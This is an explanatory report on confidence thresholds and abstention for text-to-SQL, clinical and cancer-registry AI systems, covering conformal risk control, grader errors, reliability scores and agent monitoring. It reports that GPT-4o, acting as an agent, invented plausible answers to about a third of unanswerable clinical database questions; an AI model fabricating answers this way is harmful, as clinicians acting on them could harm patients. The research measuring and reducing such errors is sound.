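Take 254 calibration questions, half of Spider-Realistic, and a target of 10%. The condition is (*W* + 1)/255 ≤ 0.10, so *W* + 1 can be at most 25.5 and the system may give at most 24 wrong answers. With these invented results, the team would choose a threshold of 0.75:

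| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (*W* + 1)/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 9 | 3.9% |
| 0.85 | 175 | 17 | 7.1% |
| 0.75 | 205 | 24 | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 212 | 26 | 10.6% |
| 0 | 254 | 43 | 17.3% |

The extra 1 allows for the next question, whose grade nobody knows yet. If someone could see the grades of all 255 questions, they could set the loosest threshold at which at most 10% of them get a wrong answer. Nothing distinguishes the new question from the other 254, so its chance of being among those answered wrongly would be at most 10%. The team cannot see the new grade, so it counts it as an error. This makes its threshold at least as strict as the one set with all 255 grades, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers, so the 10% limit still holds.

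The allowance matters most when the calibration set is small. A 10% target requires at least nine calibration questions, and a 1% target requires at least 99, even if the system makes no mistakes on them.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes the same assumption and also requires any trained model involved to stay fixed. If users start asking different kinds of questions or the company changes the model, the guarantee no longer holds. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, Kotte (2026) calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to harder ones, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

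The error-rate guarantee of conformal abstention holds even with a random confidence score, but the system would then have to decline far more of the questions it could answer correctly.

The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, and the team has only one. With 254 questions and no tied scores, more than 40% of possible calibration sets give a threshold with a true error rate above 10%, and about one in eight give a rate above 12%. Larger sets reduce this variation. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

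### Marginal risk and selective risk

Because declining to answer has a loss of 0, conformal risk control limits marginal risk, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. People who act on the answers usually care more about selective risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong. For example, if a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 60 of those wrong, its marginal risk is 60/1,000, or 6%, which meets a 10% target, but its selective risk is 60/200, or 30%. A system that answered only one question in ten would meet the target even if all its answers were wrong.

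The same procedure does not work for selective risk, because a stricter threshold can make selective risk worse. Suppose the team raises the threshold and the system withholds 50 more answers, 40 right and 10 wrong. Marginal risk falls from 6% to 5%, but selective risk rises from 30% to 50/150, or 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise this way.

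*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to selective risk by adding an allowance to the target. The allowance depends on how far removing one calibration question would move the threshold, and it is small when the score ranks answers well.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) use confidence intervals instead. For each candidate threshold, they count the calibration answers that pass it and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. They choose the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the target, or report that the target is unattainable. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target by chance, so they divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds.

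This makes the test demanding. With a target error rate of 10%, a permitted failure chance of 10% and 100 candidate thresholds, a system that answers 150 calibration questions at one of these thresholds can get at most 4 (2.7%) wrong. Even with no wrong answers, it needs at least 66 answers to pass. The proof requires the team to fix the thresholds in advance and divide the failure chance among them. The paper's printed algorithm does neither, so a team that implements the method should follow the theorem rather than the algorithm.

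Dong and Shinnou's method also covers free text, because the team supplies the rule that decides whether an answer matches the reference. The guarantee therefore applies to correctness as that rule defines it. If the rule accepts a legal answer with an irrelevant citation, that answer counts as correct under the guarantee.

Richardson calculated a similar guarantee for the 800 BIRD questions, on which GPT-4o-mini was right 45% of the time. The guarantee was possible only at the loosest target, a selective risk of 40%, and the system could then answer 16% of the questions. With the threshold Richardson chose for the same target without a guarantee, the system answered 58%.

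### The least a system must decline

A system that is often wrong cannot reach a low selective risk without declining many questions, whatever method sets the threshold. Let *m* be the base error rate, which is the share of questions the system would get wrong if it answered them all. Let *a* be the highest acceptable selective risk and *c* the coverage. Wrong answers that reach the user make up at most *ac* of all questions. Wrong answers that the system withholds make up at most 1 − *c*, because it withholds no more than that in total. Together they account for all the errors:

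*m* ≤ *ac* + (1 − *c*)

Rearranging this gives the least share of questions that the system must decline:

1 − *c* ≥ (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

With Richardson's base error rate of 0.55 and a selective risk limit of 0.10, the system must abstain on at least 0.45/0.90, or 50%, of questions. Out of 100 questions, it can give its 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, for an error rate of 5 in 50, but must withhold the other 50. A marginal risk of 10%, which counts errors as a share of all questions, is easier to reach. The system can then give 10 wrong answers with the 45 right ones and decline only 45 questions, but its selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 18%.

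Only a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one achieves the minimum. At a 20% limit, such a score would let the system answer 56% of Richardson's questions, while the combined scores that Richardson tested let it answer 9%. A better score can narrow this gap, but answering more than 56% requires a more accurate model. Kotte therefore recommends measuring the base error rate first. The most successful of Kotte's three methods could guarantee the target in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target.

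### The test on Spider-Realistic

These results assume the grades are correct. Liu and colleagues examined what happens when the grades are unreliable. Four open models, derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and trained to write SQL, each wrote 50 queries per question. The confidence score was agreement by result, and the answer was a query from the largest group with the same result. Liu and colleagues used a random half of the questions to set a threshold for a 10% marginal risk, then measured the risk on the other half. They repeated this over 200 random splits for each of three sets of samples.

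They compared two graders. One checked execution accuracy on the single database that Spider supplies for each schema, as studies that base confidence on execution results usually do. The other used the distilled test suites, which add 24 to 59 databases per schema.

| Model | Risk according to the original database | Same answers, according to the suites | Difference in points | Suites for grouping and all grading |
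|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.81% | 20.04% | 10.23 | 9.66% |
| Kwai-14B | 9.97% | 18.05% | 8.08 | 9.76% |
| Omni-32B | 9.48% | 18.99% | 9.51 | 9.41% |
| XiYan-32B | 9.84% | 12.95% | 3.11 | 10.05% |

The guarantee held under the measure used to set the threshold, with every risk just under 10%. When the same answers were scored with the suites, three of the models had about twice that risk. The researchers also calibrated on 9 of the 19 schemas and tested on the other 10, which the guarantee does not cover. Across both tests, switching to the suites' labels raised the measured risk by 2.73 to 10.23 points. The finding is the size of the increase. Some increase was certain in advance because the suites include the original database and can only reject more answers.

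A different confidence score would not have helped. Depending on the model, between 3% and 11% of all answers passed on the original database but failed on the suites. With each of six scores, the system still returned 61% to 95% of these answers instead of abstaining. Two of the scores used log-probabilities and no database. When a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples and the data does not expose it, the answer gets a high score and a passing grade, so the calibration set does not reveal the problem.

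The last column of the table shows the risk when the researchers used the suites both to group the sampled queries and to grade them. The risk returned to about 10%, and the share of questions the system answered fell by 5 to 17 percentage points. When the researchers used the suites only for grading and kept the original grouping, the system answered between 47% and 74% of the questions. Using the suites for grouping as well raised this to between 74% and 92%, at a slightly higher risk. A company can group queries this way in live use, because comparing sampled queries with one another on several databases requires no reference query.

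### What experts judged wrong

Most of the answers the suites reject are not errors of meaning, so the stricter grader's figures in the table's third column can't be taken as the true risks. Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer classify 2,779 rejected answers, including those that also failed on the original database. It attributed 35.0% to a semantic error in the generated query, 31.9% to a suspected fault in the reference query, 26.0% to a vague question and 5.8% to unrealistic data.

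Some of the faulty reference queries are easy to recognise. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query looks for "timmothy" in lower case, but the database capitalises the name, so the reference returns nothing and a query that finds the number is marked wrong. Another, meant to find the car model that saves the most gasoline, sorts miles per gallon as text, like the lap times in BIRD, and returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda.

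The suites also accept wrong answers. One reference query is meant to find students who have both cats and dogs, but it returns any first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. If one Anna has a cat and a different Anna has a dog, the query wrongly lists Anna. A generated query with the same fault returns the same results, so it passes on every database.

Checking only the rejected answers would therefore be misleading. Before anyone had checked the accepted answers for errors, the researchers counted as wrong only the rejected answers that the AI reviewer had attributed to a semantic error. On that count, the guarantee looked too cautious for all four models, and Kwai-32B's risk fell to 4.8%.

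Two SQL experts ran all 1,028 distinct queries that XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B gave as answers in one set of samples, and judged whether each answer was right without seeing the reference queries. They agreed in 97.9% of cases.

| Marginal risk at a nominal 10% | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| According to the original database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| According to the suites | 13.0% | 20.2% |
| According to the experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

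Grading on the original database understated the risk for both models. Grading on the suites understated it by 7 points for XiYan-32B and overstated it by 3 points for Kwai-32B, so a stricter grader does not provide a safe upper limit. On answers where the two experts agreed, the suite results matched their verdict 74% to 77% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original database.

The expert-judged risk was 6 to 12 points above the risk measured on the original database, depending on which of nine methods was used to count answers that the experts disagreed about or could not judge. The evidence covers only two models and one benchmark. The researchers did not include this calculation in their registered plan, and they have not released the labels for others to check.

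### How label errors affect the guarantee

The method kept the number of answers marked wrong within its limit, so the mathematics did not fail. The true marginal risk is the reported risk plus the share of questions on which the grader passes a wrong answer, minus the share on which it fails a right one. For example, suppose a system answers 850 of 1,000 questions and the grader marks 98 answers wrong, for a reported risk of 9.8%. If the grader also passed 130 wrong answers and failed 30 right ones, 198 answers were actually wrong (98 + 130 − 30), and the true risk is 19.8%. A larger calibration set does not help, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on the added questions.

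Label errors can also make a guarantee too cautious, as earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues found for some kinds of random error. If a system gives 800 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a grader that misjudges a random 5% of each fails 40 right answers and passes only two or three wrong ones, so the reported risk is too high. But a grader that runs queries makes systematic errors, because it passes wrong queries whose mistakes don't show up on its data. On both models that the experts checked, these wrong passes outnumbered the false failures.

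### Judging a score by the database that produced it

The choice of grader also affects which confidence score looks best. Suppose the question is how many customers placed an order in 2023, and each customer in the original five-row table ordered once that year. Of 50 sampled queries, 30 count orders and 20 count customers, but all return 3 on this table. The score is therefore 100%, and it looks good because a grader using the same table accepts the answer. A test suite separates the two kinds of query, which lowers the score to 60%. The answer comes from the larger group, which counts orders, so the suite rejects it and the lower score looks good. Swapping the graders makes both scores look worse, because the 100% then goes with a rejected answer and the 60% with an accepted one.

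Liu and colleagues found this pattern with all four of their scores based on execution results, on all four models. These are the AUROC figures for agreement among Kwai-32B's samples:

| Data used to compute the score | Graded on the original database | Graded on the suites |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | 0.846 | 0.743 |
| Suites | 0.804 | 0.839 |

Scores based on log-probabilities, which do not depend on any database, showed no such reversal.

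The suite-based score's advantage was smaller when experts, rather than the suites, graded the answers. With the suites' grades, its AUROC was higher than that of the score from the original database by 0.092 for Kwai-32B and 0.083 for XiYan-32B. With the experts' grades on the same questions, the lead fell to 0.070 and 0.015, and the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The scores' AUROC was also lower overall with the experts' grades. Even the suite-based score reached only 0.697 for Kwai-32B and 0.575 for XiYan-32B, so XiYan-32B's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

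A team comparing confidence scores should therefore use grades that played no part in computing the scores. Holding back half of the test databases for grading is not enough. When the researchers did this, the suite-based score's advantage hardly shrank, perhaps because both halves rely on the same reference queries.

### Guarantees for table selection and for groups of questions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, apply a guarantee before the system writes any SQL. Their model first lists the tables and columns it will need, a step called schema linking. As it writes the list, small classifiers use its internal activations to predict whether the latest word or part of a word is a mistake. If they detect one, the system stops or asks the user to confirm the table. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, the older method that conformal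 risk control extends. If each layer's classifier rules out the correct verdict at most 5% of the time, the classifiers' combined vote does so at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee does not cover the finished query. In the researchers' test, a model given exactly the right tables and columns answered 72.4% of BIRD's development questions correctly, compared with 64.5% with the whole schema. Many errors must therefore arise after schema linking. The guarantee is also an average over every piece of the list. Most pieces are correct, so the classifiers could meet the target and still miss many mistakes.

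Averages can also hide poor results on one group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions, with a single threshold meant to keep selective risk below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of question groups, the risk within groups exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

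They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty. On ARC Challenge, two of the models had no violations in 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two still went slightly over the limit in its worst group, and the other declined every question. The version they ran reuses calibration data, so the risk is only proven to stay within a margin above the target. That margin averaged under 1 point but reached about 34 points in the worst case on the small ARC set. Splitting the data between levels gives a full guarantee but leaves fewer labelled questions for each threshold.

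### Wording a certificate

Liu and colleagues recommend that a certificate name the grader used to set the threshold and the grader used to measure the result. An accurate certificate for their XiYan-32B system would read: "For questions like those in the calibration set, and on average over possible calibration sets, the system will give an answer that fails on Spider's original database to at most 10% of all questions." Because the limit is a share of all questions, it does not guarantee that nine out of ten displayed answers are correct, as someone who reads only "guaranteed error rate of 10%" may expect. It also guarantees nothing about a particular answer or department.

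To bring the certificate closer to what users expect, a company can first run its reference queries and look for obvious faults. Liu and colleagues suggest checking for queries that return nothing on the database they were written for, compare or sort numbers stored as text, or join two tables without a condition. As with code patches, experts can then grade a random sample of accepted and rejected answers to estimate both kinds of grading error.

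The company can also calibrate on expert grades alone. With 100 expert-graded questions and a 10% target, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/101 is 9.9%. The threshold is less precise with so few questions, and the true marginal risk would typically be within about 3 points of 10%. By comparison, labels from the original database understated the expert-judged risk on Spider-Realistic by 7 points for one model and 10 for the other.

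## Clinical records: questions and documents a system should decline

The text-to-SQL benchmarks Spider and BIRD contain only questions that are supposed to be answerable from their databases. Hospital staff also ask questions that cannot be answered from their records. For example, they may ask for the date of a patient's next appointment when the database stores only past visits. A system may still write a query that runs and returns a date. Any answer to such a question is wrong, and a nurse or doctor who acts on it could harm the patient, so the system has to recognise these questions and decline to answer them.

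### Questions from hospital staff

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) built *EHRSQL*, a test set based on questions that staff at a South Korean university hospital wanted to ask. They told doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers and records staff to imagine a voice assistant that could search the hospital's electronic records. The 222 respondents supplied 1,742 questions, which the researchers reduced to 174 answerable templates and 56 unanswerable ones. They then filled in the templates with patients, drugs and dates, and reworded them, to produce about 24,000 examples for two public databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Four graduate students spent five months writing the reference queries, 93% of which use a date or time column because time matters so much in hospitals.

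The researchers had asked staff not to request outside medical knowledge or the reasons for clinical decisions, but some did. One respondent asked which medication to avoid during a particular leg scan. Others asked for things the databases do not store, such as a patient's next visit or whether a patient had signed a consent form. The researchers kept these questions and made them a third of the validation and test sets.

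They trained a small version of T5 on answerable questions only. Then they set a threshold on the model's uncertainty about its least certain token. These are the results on MIMIC-III, calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Per 100 test questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Threshold | 61 | 8 | 31 |

Without a threshold, 33 of the 36 wrong answers were replies to unanswerable questions. The threshold removed most of those replies and only three right answers. However, the researchers chose it knowing that a third of the questions were unanswerable, and a hospital would not know what share of its own staff's questions are. A threshold set without that knowledge left 21 wrong answers.

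### A score with penalties for wrong answers

Unanswerable questions are harder to spot when they resemble answerable ones. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, wrote such questions, often by inventing a column that would fit naturally into the database. For example, they asked for the average attendance capacity of a set of concerts, but the database recorded only attendance, not capacity. A system averaged the attendance and returned 1326.4.

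Their reliability score gives each question a number of points, where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | – | −*c* | 1 |

An answer is right if it passes the execution accuracy test. The score is the average over all *N* questions, as a percentage. Lee and colleagues use penalties of 0, 10 and *N*. With a penalty of *N*, one wrong answer outweighs right responses to all the other questions.

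The open rubrics for SimpleQA give the same score to every abstention, but here a system gets a full point for declining a question that has no answer. The score of a program that declines everything therefore equals the percentage of questions that are unanswerable, whatever the penalty.

The EHRSQL part of the test has 1,868 questions, half of them unanswerable. In one system, GPT-4o screens out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 writes queries for the rest. A second system adds a final step in which GPT-4o checks the finished query and can withhold it. The counts below follow from the published scores:

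| | Right responses | Wrong answers | Answerable but declined | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 1,593 | 249 | 26 | 85.3 | −48.0 |
| Screening and final check | 1,072 | 20 | 776 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Declining everything | 934 | 0 | 934 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

At a penalty of 10, the first system's score is (1,593 − 10 × 249)/1,868, or −48%. It scores 28 points higher than the second system when errors carry no penalty, but 95 points lower at a penalty of 10. The two systems score the same at a penalty of about 2.3. Above about 6.9, declining every question scores higher than either system, and at 10 it scored higher than all 14 methods that the researchers tried on these questions.

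Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above zero, but this threshold is too low, because a program that never answers scores 50. The system with the final check scores well above zero, yet it correctly answered only 16% of the answerable questions. Most of its points came from refusals. A hospital should therefore count correct answers and correct refusals separately before it buys such a system.

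### The 2024 competition

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition, based on the same score, that eight teams completed. The organisers added harder unanswerable questions because simple filters could already catch most of the original ones. The test had 1,167 questions, 20% of them unanswerable.

| Team | Wrong answers | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 10 | Score, *c* = *N* |
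|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 8 | 88.2 | 81.3 | −712 |
| AIRI NLP | 29 | 68.9 | 44.0 | −2,831 |
| Saama Technologies | 20 | 53.2 | 36.1 | −1,947 |
| Project PRIMUS | 849 | 14.1 | −713.4 | −84,900 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

All eight teams kept the same rank when the penalty rose from 0 to 10, because the teams with more correct responses mostly made fewer errors too. At a penalty of *N*, Saama Technologies rose from seventh to fifth and AIRI NLP fell from fifth to seventh. A system that declined everything would have outscored every team at that penalty, including the winner, whose selective risk was at most about 1%.

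The largest penalty is awkward to use because it grows with the test set. With the same error rate on 10,000 questions, the winner would have scored about −6,800 instead of −712. A hospital that wants a strict standard would do better to choose a fixed penalty or report the number of wrong answers.

Some of the success may not carry over to a hospital. Lee and colleagues note that further training on the test questions, with labels guessed by a model, worked well on a fixed test but may not suit live use. The competition's database covers only 100 patients, so some wrong queries may have passed the grading.

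### Stopping an agent early or withholding its answer

Newer systems often work as agents, which run a query, read the result and choose the next step. An agent that fails wastes time as well as giving a wrong answer. In the runs studied in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o invented answers to a third of the unanswerable questions. It took an average of 3.35 steps when it invented an answer and 2.12 when it correctly declined.

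They built a monitor called Sentinel, which leaves the agent unchanged and can intervene at three points. Two small text classifiers read the agent's notes, queries and database results:

1. Before the first step, one classifier estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the system declines if the estimate is too low. The classifier repeats this check after every step. Its threshold wrongly stopped at most 0.5% of answerable questions in the calibration set.
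2. During the run, the other classifier estimates the probability that the agent will end with a right answer. The system stops the run if the estimate falls too low.
3. At the end, the system shows the answer only if its estimated probability of being right reaches *c*/(1 + *c*), the usual threshold for a penalty of *c*.

The third rule is slightly too lenient for the reliability score, because declining an unanswerable question earns a point. If a question has probability *u* of being unanswerable, the exact threshold is (*c* + *u*)/(1 + *c*). With a penalty *c* of 1 and a *u* of 20%, the threshold is 60% instead of 50%. Song and colleagues found that using the exact threshold changed no score by more than 0.01, because the first check had already removed most unanswerable questions.

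They used 6,179 EHRSQL questions for training, 2,160 for calibration and 2,101 for the final test, with no template shared between the sets. At a penalty of 1, the monitor had this effect on GPT-4o:

| Per 100 test questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45 | 39 | 16 |
| GPT-4o with the monitor | 38 | 17 | 45 |

The reliability score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.08 to 0.24, compared with 0.03 for declining everything. Selective risk fell from 46% to 31%, which is still far too high for decisions about patients. At penalties of 4 and 9, GPT-4o alone scored −1.08 and −3.02. The monitor raised these scores to 0.02 and 0.03, but only by withholding nearly every answer. It estimated more than a 90% chance that the answer was right on only three test questions.

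At these higher penalties, none of the other four agents did significantly better than declining everything either. GPT-4o-mini came closest, answering 17% of questions at a penalty of 4 and getting 86% of those right.

Early stopping saved 13% of GPT-4o's steps at a penalty of 1 without lowering the score. Across the five agents, it saved 13% to 28% of steps and lowered the score by at most 0.01 points. The savings reached 70% for one agent at the highest penalty, but a hospital that expects to withhold almost every answer could save all the steps by not running the agent.

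Reading the run improved the correctness estimate more for some agents than for others. Between seeing the question alone and reaching the end of the run, the estimate's AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.920 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but only from 0.705 to 0.762 for GPT-4o. Qwen's failed runs contained obvious signs such as database errors, while GPT-4o's looked much like its successful ones. Song and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as agents improve, which is a serious concern because GPT-4o is already an old model.

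The size of the benefit depends heavily on the grader. A result of 90 should match a reference of 90.0, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge answers that did not match exactly. It changed the grade from wrong to right for about a quarter of all answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 93, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on only 69 of those. It wrongly accepted answers almost as often as it wrongly rejected them, or the reverse, so the average accuracy may be about right. Under exact matching, only 52% of the answers the monitor let through were right, compared with 69% under GPT-4o-mini's grading, and GPT-4o's lead over declining everything shrank from 0.21 to 0.03.

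The test was also easy in one respect, because many of the unanswerable questions were short topic labels, and a simple classifier could recognise them from their wording with an AUROC of 0.955. They made up only 3% of the test questions, so they had little effect on the overall score. Complete, plausible questions from staff about missing data would be a harder test of the first check.

### Withholding sentences from a summary

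A summary of a medical record is seldom entirely right or wrong, so a system can judge each sentence separately. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence by how strongly the model drew on a particular part of the source. The scores are based on attention weights, which the model calculates as it writes and which determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. For each token in the summary, the method averages these weights across the model, adds them up for each source sentence, and takes the largest total as the token's score. It then combines the token scores into one score for the summary sentence. If the weights are spread thinly over the source, the score is low, and the model may have invented the statement.

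One study tested HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training, and Qwen3-8B, a general model, on 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients and 1,603 radiology reports. The source fully supported 61.7% of the sentences HuatuoGPT wrote.

| Sentences kept, HuatuoGPT | Share supported by the source |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% |
| 80% | 72.6% |
| 60% | 76.8% |
| 40% | 80.4% |

If the system withholds the 20 lowest-scoring sentences out of 100, it removes about 16 unsupported sentences and 4 supported ones, but 22 of the remaining 80 are still unsupported. Even after it withholds 60% of the text, about one in five of the remaining sentences is unsupported.

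The method hardly worked for Qwen3-8B. Its support rate rose from 62.2% to only 64% or 65% at moderate thresholds, and fell below 62.2% when the system kept fewer than 20% of the sentences. The AUROC was 0.586 for Qwen, compared with 0.767 for HuatuoGPT. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes the attention weights more informative, but two models are too few to establish this. A simpler score, the similarity in meaning between a summary sentence and the closest source sentence, did about as well for HuatuoGPT (0.764) and better for Qwen (0.697).

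Claude Opus 4.6 labeled each sentence as supported by the source or not. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and report agreement in line with earlier studies. For each model, they also chose the best way of combining token scores after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the AUROC figures.

A doctor needs a summary to include the important facts as well as be supported by the source. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still have support for every sentence, and the allergy may be missing because the system withheld a correct sentence about it. Yan and colleagues suggest that the system could highlight doubtful sentences for a clinician to check instead of deleting them, which would keep the sentence about the allergy in the summary.

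### Exam questions with facts removed

A case description can also omit a fact that a doctor would need to make a decision. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models notice such omissions. They took multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing test set and from AMBOSS, a company that makes study material for doctors. They made three variants of each question: one with an added option to abstain, one with an essential detail removed by GPT-4.1-mini, and one with both changes.

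Adding the option to abstain made most models less certain, and removing the detail had a much smaller effect. In a safe system, removing the detail would have the larger effect, since the missing fact is the real reason for doubt. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in reasoning mode switched on.

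Human reviewers then examined a sample of the questions with missing details and judged abstention medically appropriate in 77.6% of cases. The models abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where it was appropriate, and when they did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. These percentages fit a sample as small as 49 questions, with 38 that called for abstention and 7 abstentions by the models, 5 of them appropriate. If the sample was that small, the 13.2% could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, and the 71.4% is very uncertain. Even at 27%, the models would answer most of the questions they should decline.

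In a real consultation, the system could ask for the missing fact before declining to answer. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to phrase the questions and interpret the patient's words. A separate statistical program keeps a probability for each disease and picks the question expected to narrow them down most. It gives a diagnosis once one disease's probability passes a threshold, and abstains if it runs out of questions first. This combination outperformed language models alone, though the patients were simulated and the list of possible diseases was fixed in advance.

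### Automatic coding in US cancer registries

Cancer registries in the United States already use thresholds of this kind. Registry staff read pathologists' reports and assign codes for each tumour's location, cell type and other features. MOSSAIC, a project of the National Cancer Institute and the Department of Energy, automates part of this work. Its programs choose from fixed lists, such as 70 tumour locations, and do not write text, but they too need a rule for which cases to leave to people.

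A National Cancer Institute manual confirms that the registries' shared software uses these programs to code reports. According to the institute's workshop slides, Georgia, Utah and Louisiana began using them between May and August 2021, and automatic coding then became the default. The software forwards the reports it cannot code. Each predicted code comes with a confidence score that can be used to tune accuracy, according to *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI systems.

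*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports a required accuracy of at least 97%. Other National Cancer Institute slides show actual accuracy above 98% across all fields, with 23% to 27% of reports coded automatically, so people still handle about three-quarters of the reports.

The registries' earlier goals favored automation more. In *Why I'm not Answering* (2020), the goals were at least 95% accuracy and at most 50% abstention, and the researchers prioritized coverage if a model could not meet both. Their model declined a whole report if its confidence in any one field was too low, which helps explain why coverage can be so low. If each of five fields met the confidence threshold in 80% of reports, independently of the others, all five would meet it in only 33%. Similarly, if each field were 98% accurate and errors were independent, all five fields would be right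 in only about 90% of reports.

In 2023, the trade magazine For The Record reported that the 12 registries using the system reviewed more than four million reports a year, and that it saved about 14,000 hours of staff time. If the system coded about a quarter of those reports, or one million, it saved roughly 50 seconds on each. Coding a quarter of the reports can be worthwhile when the volume is large and trained people are available to code the rest.

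### The cost of declining

The reliability score gives 0, not a penalty, for declining an answerable question, even though someone still has to find the answer. The monitored GPT-4o agent left about 45 of every 100 questions unanswered, and at most 3 of those had no answer in the database. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to write a query by hand, answering the other 42 would take 14 hours.

When the system declines, a doctor who needs the figure now may search the record in a hurry and misread it. A hospital should therefore compare the system's error rate with that of whatever people do instead. The hospital can also include the delay in the score. If declining an answerable question loses half a point and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 85%.

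Explaining why the system declined a question can save some of the lost time. A nurse who reads that the database holds no future appointments can go straight to the booking system, while one who reads only "unable to answer" may rephrase the question several times. If the data exists but the query is doubtful, the system can pass the question to an analyst. A monitor that estimates missing data and doubtful queries separately, such as the one by Song and colleagues, can support both responses.

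A system can also decline some patients' cases more often than others'. To reach 97% accuracy, the model in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* had to abstain on every case of some rare or easily confused cancer types. Suppose a registry receives 900 reports on common cancers and 100 on rare ones, and the system codes 270 of the common reports and none of the rare. Its overall coverage is 27%, but that figure doesn't show that every patient with a rare cancer has to wait for a person to code their report.

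The people who code those reports may well be more accurate than the program, so manual coding won't necessarily make the records worse. But if there is a backlog, information on rare cancers will reach researchers later. Lowering the threshold for rare cancers would speed up their coding but cause more errors, and a few errors can distort the statistics when there are only 100 cases. A registry could instead keep the strict threshold and put the declined reports on rare cancers at the front of the manual queue. To see whether that is necessary, it has to measure coverage and waiting time separately for each type of cancer.

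## From a question log to a live threshold: a worked example

A wholesaler of restaurant supplies wants to let its staff ask questions about the company database in everyday language. A language model turns each question into an SQL query, and software runs the query and gives the result a confidence score from 0 to 1. The company has to decide which answers to show staff and which questions to send to its analysts. The wholesaler and all its figures are invented, but the steps apply to any system whose answers people can check.

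Official guidance covers only some of these steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint document from nine countries and the European Union, explains how to choose and run existing tests but not how to build new ones. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's technology regulator, goes further and encourages companies to write their own tests for specialised uses.

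### Listing the errors that matter

The team first lists the mistakes the model could make and their consequences. A wrong stock figure sends someone to an empty shelf. A wrong credit limit lets a customer buy on credit when the company would have refused. The model may also give a plausible number when asked something the database cannot answer, such as a rival's prices.

The team estimates that a right answer saves 20 minutes and that an average wrong one takes 6 hours and 20 minutes to correct, or 19 times as long. If staff compared every figure with an invoice before acting on it, a wrong answer would take up only about 80 minutes, or 4 times as long. The acceptable level of error also depends on the subject. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which draws on tests of real applications, gives the example that a clinical application has a lower tolerance for error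 than a customer-service chatbot.

Some mistakes are too serious to average with the rest. A system must meet the limits on these, which IMDA calls "hard-gates", whatever its overall score. The wholesaler's analysts write 40 questions about rare and expensive situations, such as a supplier that changed its name mid-year and could receive the same payment twice. A single wrong answer stops the launch. Passing all 40 shows only that the system handles the cases the analysts thought of. Even if the 40 were a random sample of such situations, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

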